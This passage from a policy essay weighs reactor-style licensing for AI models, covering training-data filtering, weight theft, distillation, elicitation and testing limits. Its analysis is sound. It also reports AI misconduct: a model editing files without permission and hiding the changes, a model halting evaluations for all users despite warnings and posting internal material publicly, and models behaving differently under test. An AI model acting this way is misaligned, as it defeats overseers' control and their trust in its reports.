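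Their filter worked in two stages. First, a program searched every training document for a list of specialist terms. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small language model then checked the rest and estimated whether each one contained the unwanted material or only ordinary biology. This second stage used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged by the word search, about 8% of the pre-training data.

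They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on everything. In one test, each model had to judge each possible answer to a question separately. The filtered models did no better than chance, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They still lacked most of the missing knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on the filtered-out subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, had typically failed within several hundred steps.

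When O'Brien's group fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text, those trained on filtered data learned nothing more about the dangerous subject. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working after the same fine-tuning. So in 2025, as in Qi's experiments two years earlier, a well-meaning customer could undo a safeguard by accident, but filtering seems to avoid this.

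The filtered models could still use an answer if the prompt included a passage containing it, so a scaffold with a search tool could supply much of what the developer had left out. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with the search tool could find the same passages without the model. They also accept that 10,000 steps is not much training, and think a lack of good data on the subject might be the larger obstacle for someone modifying a model. Their models were small, had no training as chatbots, and answered multiple-choice questions about facts, which is much easier than planning or carrying out a project.

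Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for general tendencies. When other groups removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from relatively few documents, while a tendency to be abusive does not depend on any particular fact. Emergent misalignment appears to be similar. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues in which models pre-trained on each of four versions of the data became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the version that had produced the least misalignment beforehand.

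Moonshot has applied the idea to a model near the frontier, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. It planned to publish the full weights by 4 November. The company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

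Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

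Without the filtering, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points from one model to the next. The filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth of the increase. It kept the new model below a rival already available, which was roughly Moonshot's aim, but the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

The effect was probably so much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance* for two reasons. First, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it would have inherited whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Second, finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as writing or repairing a program, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. The scores describe the model as released and do not measure how much fine-tuning a third party would need to recover the missing 9.5 points.

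### Who is responsible for a modified model

Suppose a company fine-tunes another developer's model for use as a school tutor, and the tutor gives a child dangerous advice. The original developer created the model's abilities, but the company chose how to change it and who would use it. Qi and colleagues discussed such a case in 2023 and thought it unclear whether anyone would be liable under the law at the time. If the original model could not have caused the harm without fine-tuning, the modification might break the causal link between its developer and the harm. They argued that the tutoring company should invest as much in safety as the original developer, rather than rely only on the developer's work.

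There is a good argument for placing more of the duty on the original developer. The developer knows what it trained the model on and which dangerous abilities it found, and a filter it applies once protects every later version. Research on emergent misalignment also suggests that some models are much more susceptible to it than others, and a modifier cannot easily find out in advance how susceptible a given model is. A small company would struggle to repeat or pay for a frontier developer's safety tests.

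The developer cannot foresee every use of a model. The third party that modifies the model picks the data, decides when to stop training and knows who the users will be. If developers were liable for everything that others did with their models, they would have a strong reason to stop publishing weights. Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by helping more organisations inspect and protect their own software, and any such benefit would be lost if developers stopped publishing them.

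It would be reasonable to divide responsibility for safety according to what each party can control. A provider that runs a fine-tuning service sees the data and operates the resulting model, so it can be expected to test each version. A developer that publishes weights can do most of its safety work only before release. After release, the company that offers a modified model to the public is best placed to test it, because only that company knows both how the model was changed and what it is meant to do.

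Even this could create an enormous amount of work, because people fine-tune models to match a company's writing style, sort customer complaints or translate technical manuals, and a regulator could not review every version individually. Most of these versions are probably harmless. Only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models became consistently misaligned, even though the training data was deliberately bad, and Domingues and colleagues found almost no effect from harmless data. Requiring a full review for minor changes, such as training a model to write shorter emails, would make little sense.

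However, an exemption for small changes would not solve the problem, because the size of a change does not determine how much harm it does. Schreiber and Goldstein's secure and insecure datasets had the same number of examples and took the same computing power, but only the insecure one made DeepSeek-V3.1 describe shooting someone. Longer training made misalignment more likely when the data was bad, but DeepSeek-V3.1 had passed its last safe point after only eight of about 40 steps. A size limit low enough to deny such cases the exemption would also deny it to a great many harmless versions.

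A short compulsory test would be more practical than a full review. At the 5% false-alarm risk and 80% power used in the earlier calculations for rare failures, a tester needs only about 120 independent prompts per version to detect a rise in misaligned answers from zero to 6%. A fine-tuning service could run the test automatically and send only the versions that fail, or those meant for sensitive uses, for closer examination. The test would miss misalignment that appears only after a particular trigger, and nobody could make a private user of downloaded weights run it.

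## Copying, release and theft of model weights

A private user of downloaded weights can stay hidden from the regulator in a way that a reactor's owner cannot. Someone who steals a reactor's drawings still has to find a site, pour concrete and buy enriched uranium, and would struggle to do any of it unnoticed. But an AI model's weights are both the design and the working product. To use a copy, a person also needs the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) and a computer that can run it. RAND, an American research organisation, studied how developers could protect weights (RAND, 2024). It considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

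### What a copy costs

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It puts the weights of a frontier model at terabytes of storage. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and uses one byte for each, which makes a file of one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes

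8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. If a drive to hold the copy costs $100, GPT-4's reported training budget would have paid for 780,000 copies. Running one is cheap too. RAND's estimate in 2024 was less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Easy copying matters most when a regulator wants to revoke a licence. A reactor stays where it is after its owner loses the licence, and the owner would eventually need new fuel from suppliers that also need licences. Revoking a model's licence works only against people the regulator can find, and whether it can find them depends on how they got their copies.

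### Hosting by several cloud companies

Customers can reach Anthropic's Claude through Anthropic or through other companies' cloud platforms (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In such arrangements, the developer controls the weights and a few large companies supply the machines under contract. A regulator could count these companies and their data centres, and require the developer to keep the list current. Counting the copies of the weights would not be useful, because hosting software starts more when demand rises and stops them when it falls. Revoking the licence would also work, since every host is a known business that could be penalised for not complying.

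The licence would then cover a changing list of sites, and each new site is another place where the weights could be stolen. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's document, Anthropic says protecting weights is getting harder partly because it keeps adding capacity from providers whose security is uneven. RAND warns that one poorly protected copy can undo good security everywhere else.

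### Public release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can obtain a copy. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of copies, because one download can supply a thousand servers, and an automated system may fetch the same file every day. Open-weight models are widely used, however. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that they made up eight of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Chinese developers built seven of the eight. In Mozilla's survey of software developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. These figures don't measure how much people run models privately.

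Revoking the developer's licence could stop it from publishing more models but would not affect private copies. RAND's report on protecting weights excludes published models because securing particular copies of them no longer has any value.

The published models are also close to the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, and no open-weight model had beaten it. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

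Other estimates are similar or somewhat larger. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are not public. Public scores may therefore make open models look slightly better than they are. Raschka points out that closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

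A lag of three to ten months is short for a regulator. If the regulator kept a hosted model off the market because of a dangerous ability, an open-weight model might match the hosted model's general score within a year. The open model might lack the dangerous ability if its developer had filtered the training data, but the regulator could not assume so.

### Theft

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. It also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers each level could probably stop.

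| Level | Attackers it should stop | One measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, not on local devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
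| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

In 2024 RAND said security level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed strongly about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

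More recent estimates put the leading companies at or near SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after a series of incidents at Anthropic in 2026, rates the leading companies' security as roughly equivalent to SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives a slightly lower estimate, saying that most are finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few may have begun on SL4. The speaker stresses that this is a guess, because companies do not publish the information.

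Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that can exploit unknown software flaws, and the company says no frontier developer can stop such attackers, according to the blogger's summary. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments soon.

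Unauthorised access to a model is much easier to end if the weights have not leaked. In April 2026 contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors obtained a key that let them use several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody can contain leaked weights this way. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

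A thief has good reason to hide a stolen copy, so the regulator cannot count it. The thief also loses nothing if the government revokes the developer's licence. The stolen copy lacks the developer's safeguards too. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5, the public product, has broader filters, so anyone who stole its weights would have Mythos 5. A licence can do more before a theft, by making security a condition of approval. But if a regulator required SL5 today, probably no developer would qualify.

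### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation copies some of the original model's ability but none of its weights, so even perfect security around the weights would not prevent it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses several Chinese companies of doing this to Claude covertly, through networks of fraudulent accounts. It gives these totals:

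| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

In February Anthropic had reported 16 million exchanges by three laboratories, so Alibaba's campaign alone was more than nine times as large. These attributions are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it accuses. OpenAI has made a similar accusation, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

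The number of exchanges does not show how much the new models improved. But Anthropic's August report treats about 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attack if the resulting model measurably improves at coding, hacking or biology. Distillation does not carry over the original model's safeguards, and Anthropic found in its own experiments that it can help a model reach dangerous capabilities even when the transcripts contain little about the dangerous subjects.

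When a company distills Claude by training another model on its answers, the company holds the new model, often in another country. A register of copies of Claude would not include that model, because its weights are different. A government could stop the supply of new answers by revoking Claude's licence, but this would not make the distilled model less capable.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

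A regulator that has the weights of both an unfamiliar model and a licensed one can compare them to check whether the first was derived from the second. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they have the same architecture. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy stays close to the original. The comparison gets harder after long retraining or merging with another model. It can also fail if someone has reordered the units inside the network, which hides the correspondence between the weights without changing the model's answers.

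When the suspect model is available only as a hosted service, the regulator has to work from its answers. It can check whether they are much closer to the supposed parent's than to those of unrelated models. Distillation can produce a false match, since it makes answers similar without shared weights. A provider can also produce one by passing off another model's answers as its own model's. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's. A tester who sampled those replies might have concluded from Claude's own answers that Kimi descended from Claude.

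Before releasing a model, a developer can fingerprint it by training it to give an odd answer to a secret prompt. An unrelated model would be very unlikely to give that answer, so a match is strong evidence that a model is a copy. A model that doesn't give the answer may still be a copy, because later training may have erased the fingerprint or a filter may have blocked it.

Even a fairly accurate test would be a poor way to search for descendants. Suppose a provenance test caught 69% of real descendants and wrongly flagged 6.9% of other models, rates similar to those of *API-TAIL* for substituted models, and a regulator ran it on 10,000 models of which 100 were really descendants. It would flag 69 of the 100, plus 6.9% of the other 9,900, which is 683. The share of flagged models that were real descendants would be

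69 ÷ (69 + 683) ≈ 9%.

Such a test would be more useful for examining a model that somebody already had reason to suspect.

A regulator can more easily check which weights a host is running if the host cooperates. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a prototype, running on its live service, that verifies whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. A licensed provider could use something similar to show a regulator which weights it was running, but a thief would not install it.

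### Whether developers should publish weights

Open weights let outsiders do research that a hosted service does not allow, such as Schreiber and Goldstein's work on when misalignment begins during fine-tuning. But *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the training data details that the standard definition of open source requires. Researchers can therefore test these models thoroughly but often cannot trace a behaviour to its origin.

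Another argument for releasing weights is competition. The cost of a task falls dramatically once a freely licensed model can do it, according to the newsletter Interconnects. People who use a hosted model also have to send their data to the provider, as ekr (2026) notes in a draft paper on AI security policy. Running a model locally avoids this, but an untrustworthy developer could have trained it to behave maliciously, so ekr wants trusted developers to offer both hosted models and models that people can run themselves. Mozilla's examples include farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. A licensing rule for frontier models need not cover a model like that.

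Supporters of release also argue that regulators should judge a model's risk against tools people already have, because one more model adds little danger if a comparable one is available. Moonshot followed this reasoning when it decided to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score below that of a rival open model. But the baseline rises with every release. Reactors have a fixed dose limit, while developers who compare each model with the last one published have no such limit, so many small increases in risk could add up to a large one. The tools already available also pose risks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates.

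The main argument against releasing weights is that a developer cannot take them back if people later find a dangerous ability. A developer that waits can still publish next year. But waiting disadvantages researchers and customers, and it achieves little if a rival publishes something equivalent in the meantime. Irreversibility therefore matters most for models that are clearly more capable than anything already public, and a regulator could reasonably concentrate on those. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

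### Computing power as a remaining point of control

Anyone who has the weights of a very large model still needs hardware that can run it. On the index that Mozilla uses, the best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below it. Developers in Mozilla's survey named infrastructure and computing costs more often than any other obstacle to using open models.

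Governments have some control over the hardware. TSMC in Taiwan makes the majority of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Anthropic argues that limits on chip exports restrict both the training of new models and the scale of distillation. Horowitz and Kahn think such controls only gain time, and that the policy question is how to use it.

Controlling computing power works best against large operations. A company that serves a published model to millions of people needs data centres, and a regulator can find those and order the company to stop. A small group that wants help with one cyberattack may only need to rent a server for a few hours. The cloud company would know who rented the server, but not necessarily which model was running on it.

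This hold also weakens over time for any given level of ability. Mozilla reports that the price of using the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, which means it halved roughly every seven and a half months. Computing needs have probably fallen more slowly, because competition explains part of the drop in price. If they fell as fast as prices, a task that takes 16 servers today would need only one in about two and a half years.

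## Capabilities discovered after a model has been tested

The price of running a model also affects how well anyone can test it. A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails a dangerous task with one prompt, set of tools and amount of computing time might complete it with others. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls it critical to safety work because it helps testers avoid underestimating a model.

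### How the same weights come to do more

Prompting is the method that takes the fewest resources. A tester can put a few solved examples before the question, or ask the model to reason step by step, which lets it build on results it has already written down. Tools make up for particular weaknesses. A calculator prevents arithmetic errors, and a search engine supplies facts the model never learned. A scaffold can divide a long job into parts, keep notes, run the model's code and return the error messages to the model. It can also collect a hundred answers to one question and pick the one a checking program rates highest.

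Fine-tuning alters the weights, but a small amount can teach a model to use a tool or to stop refusing requests. The tester can also allow more computing time, so that the model reasons for longer, corrects its mistakes or makes more attempts.

A tester who tries only one of these methods may miss what another would reveal. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), models trained to work without a scaffold still scored lower than models of the same size that had one. Larger models, or ones that reasoned for longer, could sometimes close the gap.

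Better scaffolds also keep appearing after a model's release. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights stayed fixed. Its own scaffolds helped somewhat, and those from stronger models helped much more. The best scaffolds exploited regularities in the test questions, so some of the gain may not carry over to other work. Even so, a model's capabilities next year may depend partly on models that did not exist when a regulator tested it.

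### Measuring the gain

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare, since ten extra points in mathematics may mean more or less than ten in programming. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first systematic estimate by converting such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used in training to get the same improvement without the new technique. Suppose a model trained with computing power C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without the technique would need C′ to reach that score. Then

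compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C.

Toolformer, a model from 2023 with 6.7 billion weights, shows how the calculation works. Its developers fine-tuned an existing model to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Training the original model had taken about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and the fine-tuning added only about a thousandth of that. With its tools, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had taken about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. The ratio is

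(3.1 × 10²³) ÷ (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 21.

Toolformer outperformed the larger model, so Davidson's group puts the gain on those tests at more than 20. On translation, the gain was about 1, meaning no real improvement, even though one of Toolformer's tools was a translator.

The group's other estimates include these:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
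|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on some others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| LATS, a scaffold that explores many possible solutions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |

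Davidson's group calculated the figures from other researchers' results and has little confidence in any single figure. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does best. Some comparisons, including the one between Toolformer and GPT-3, involve models that differ in more than size. The group found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when it repeated the calculation with newer models. Gains from several techniques probably do not multiply, because each technique leaves less for the next to improve.

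The ratio has no meaning when an unaided model cannot do the task at all. In one of the group's examples, researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the system synthesised several substances. More training would not let a model do this without the equipment.

In 2025 Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the method to models trained to reason at length before answering. It estimated a gain of about 9 for OpenAI's o1 over GPT-4o on a test of advanced science, and of roughly 10 across three tests of science and mathematics. For a pair of Claude models, the extra training and the longer reasoning contributed about equally, but estimates of the gain for that pair ranged from 1 to 100. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studied training methods, let the gain vary with computing power because some methods help more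 at larger scales. A regulator therefore could not safely apply a gain measured on GPT-3 to a frontier model.

AISI's 2026 paper *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of computing time more directly. It estimates how long a cyber task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For the best models, this time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million. AISI reported in earlier work that until late 2025 a higher limit rarely changed such results, because models lost track of long tasks and recovered poorly from failures.

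The benefit of a larger computing budget varies between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the budgets that published tests usually allow with much larger ones. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but by only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test that already had a large budget. Newer models usually did better with large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, so a budget that was adequate for testing older models may be too low for newer ones.

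A low token limit is still useful in some tests. AISI found that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, recent models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. A regulator might need a capped test to compare models and a separate, expensive one to find out what a model can do.

Davidson's group recommended that developers test with the best available techniques and leave a safety buffer by taking precautions before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. On AISI's figures, a regulator worried about 14-hour tasks but testing with the smaller budget would have to act when a model reached 2 hours. The right buffer is hard to choose because it also has to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet.

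### The HAWK attack

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model solved 35 challenges from a hacking benchmark in all ten attempts at each and built working attacks on part of the Firefox browser. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished this exercise, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. Its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. The system card's cyber section reports no attempt to find an unknown mathematical flaw in a method of encryption or digital signature.

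HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. An international team designed it to resist attacks by future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on it.

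HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it in an attack, but they did not know whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Mythos Preview found one. The expected work needed to recover a key from the smallest version, HAWK-256, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on larger keys remain impractical. But the discovery effectively halves the key strength, so HAWK would need keys twice as long for the same security, which would remove much of its appeal. Nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real systems.

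An Anthropic researcher ran several copies of the model together in a scaffold that gave them access to mathematical software and published papers. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mainly gave advice on managing the project. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another made it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, so the discovery came no more than twelve weeks after the April announcement.

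Another result from the same work shows how much a few sentences of prompting can matter. Anthropic asked the model to improve on the best attacks against weakened versions of AES, a widely used cipher. The first runs produced nothing, and the model reported that there was nothing easy to find. A tester who stopped there would have recorded a failure. A researcher instead replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting, and the model then rewrote its scaffold to look for new ideas. After a few more messages of encouragement and several days' work, it had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best of its kind.

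### What a test at release would have had to spend

AISI's longest runs used 100 million tokens. The best of these with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, cost about $80, according to Bowley in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, so a similar run would cost about $400. The HAWK work cost as much as 250 such runs.

The $100,000 also covers only the search itself, after someone had chosen HAWK. In April, a tester would have had to decide which of many schemes to examine. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which Anthropic and academic partners published in July, contains 191 tasks based on real cryptographic schemes. At $100,000 each, one run on every task would cost $19.1 million. One run may also miss a flaw that another would find. If each run had a one-in-four chance of success, a tester would need 11 runs to have a 95% chance of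 finding the flaw, since 0.75¹¹ is about 0.04. Eleven runs on all 191 tasks would cost about $210 million, more than the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. This estimate is probably too high, because many of the tasks are easier than HAWK, but it covers only one branch of computer security.

A regulator would mainly want to know whether the model could discover new attacks on real cryptographic schemes, so it could test a sample instead of trying to find every attack. In the *CryptanalysisBench* tests, for example, two Claude models independently found the same previously unreported attack on an encryption scheme called SpoC. Spending as much on each of ten schemes as was spent on HAWK would cost $1 million, which a frontier developer could afford. The tester would still have to think of testing cryptography, and someone would have to check the answers. Two Anthropic researchers needed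 nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct.

Anthropic credits the HAWK attack to Mythos Preview, not a retrained successor. A rule like 50.59 would not have reopened the model's safety case, because nobody had proposed changing the model. This is the main argument for re-testing models on a schedule as well as after updates. Later searches are also likely to be cheaper. If the price of this kind of work halved every seven and a half months, as the price of GPT-4's level of ability has, the HAWK search would cost about $10,000 after two years.

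### Rare failures and the rule of three

A regulator also needs to know how often a model does something harmful when nobody is trying to make it. Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n,

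because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.3%. For a service that handles a million requests a day, that would still allow 3,000 failures a day. A bound of one in a million requires about three million clean trials. If the tester's monitoring software recognises only half of all failures, it requires six million.

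Anthropic reported that its monitoring found clear cases of Mythos Preview covering up wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. All of the cases came from earlier versions of the model. In one, the model edited files without permission and made sure the changes would not appear in the project's history. Anthropic warns that the rate may be higher in other settings, such as those where it is more obvious that a cover-up is possible.

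When a test finds no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below three divided by the number of trials, with about 95% confidence. This assumes that the trials are a fair sample of later use. Suppose a model fails once in every 1,000 attempts to move a company's database, and such requests make up one in 10,000 of the total. The overall failure rate is one in ten million, so three million trials would probably find no failures, and the tester would report a bound of one in a million. If a database company then becomes a customer and these requests grow to a tenth of the total, the failure rate rises to one in 10,000, a hundred times the reported bound, although the model has not changed. The bound is even less useful against someone who searches for a prompt that causes the failure, since that person can use the prompt repeatedly.

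### The gap between tests and real use

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than 100 experts, concludes that evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

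In February 2026, before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic reviewed an early version's behaviour for 24 hours, was satisfied, and made the model widely available to its staff. In use, early versions occasionally took reckless measures to finish a task. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time, it posted internal technical material on a public website. Anthropic says it was unaware of this level of risk when it first deployed these versions. Its automated audits were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents happened.

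Testers may not have the version that users receive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that some evaluations of Mythos Preview used an early version that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. A regulator could prevent this mistake by comparing hashes of the tested and released weights.

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice, so a score is a lower bound on the model's capabilities only in conditions like those of the test. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI cannot say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. In half of McFadyen's main experiment, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct, which a real user often cannot provide.

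### Reactors have surprised their regulators too

A supporter of reactor-style licensing can fairly object that reactor reviews have also missed problems. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room indicator showed that the valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The plant had a licence and an approved safety analysis, but the reviewers had not foreseen this combination of a mechanical fault and a misunderstanding. Regulators kept licensing reactors after the accident, so late discoveries alone are not enough to rule out licensing AI models.

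No list of analysed accidents is complete, but reactor licensing does not depend on the list alone. The dose calculation assumes a release of radioactive material into the containment, whatever the cause. The containment at Three Mile Island therefore held in nearly all the radioactive material, even though nobody had analysed that accident.

The amount of fuel in the core limits the harm a reactor can do, and an operator cannot give the plant a new function by running it cleverly. Nobody can calculate a similar limit from a model's weights. A new prompt or scaffold can produce an ability that the reviewers never considered, and a popular model has millions of users who might discover it.

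For a model, the closest equivalent to a containment building is a restriction that works even if nobody knows everything the model can do. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's skill with software flaws, but this also kept the public from using it to attack cryptographic schemes, months before Anthropic reported that ability. A major drawback was that the restriction also denied the public all the model's harmless uses, whereas a containment building does not stop a reactor from supplying electricity.

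## Licensing the developer, the model or the deployment

Anthropic itself decided that only selected partners could use Mythos Preview. A government that wanted a say in such decisions could license the company, the model, or particular uses of the model. A reactor licence covers the company, the plant and what the plant may do. In AI, the company, the model and its uses do not correspond one to one, because one company trains many models and thousands of other companies use each model.

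A model licence would work much like an aircraft type certificate. The regulator would examine test results for one model before its release. The holder could then offer that model, but would have to apply again for the next one.

Under a developer licence, the regulator would examine how a company tests and protects its models, and who there can stop a release, before the company trained a frontier model. It would keep inspecting afterwards. The company could then train, update and release models without seeking approval each time, as long as it followed the approved procedures.

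A deployment licence would cover one use, such as a chatbot that advises hospital patients. Before the service opened, the regulator would examine all of it, including the filters, tools and staff around the model. The holder could not use the same system for anything else.

### Licensing the model

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made an early case for regulating models. They warned that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that capabilities spread to other people. They discussed licences as one way to enforce safety standards. They suggested standards that included a risk assessment before deployment and monitoring after it, so their proposal did not rely on a single approval.

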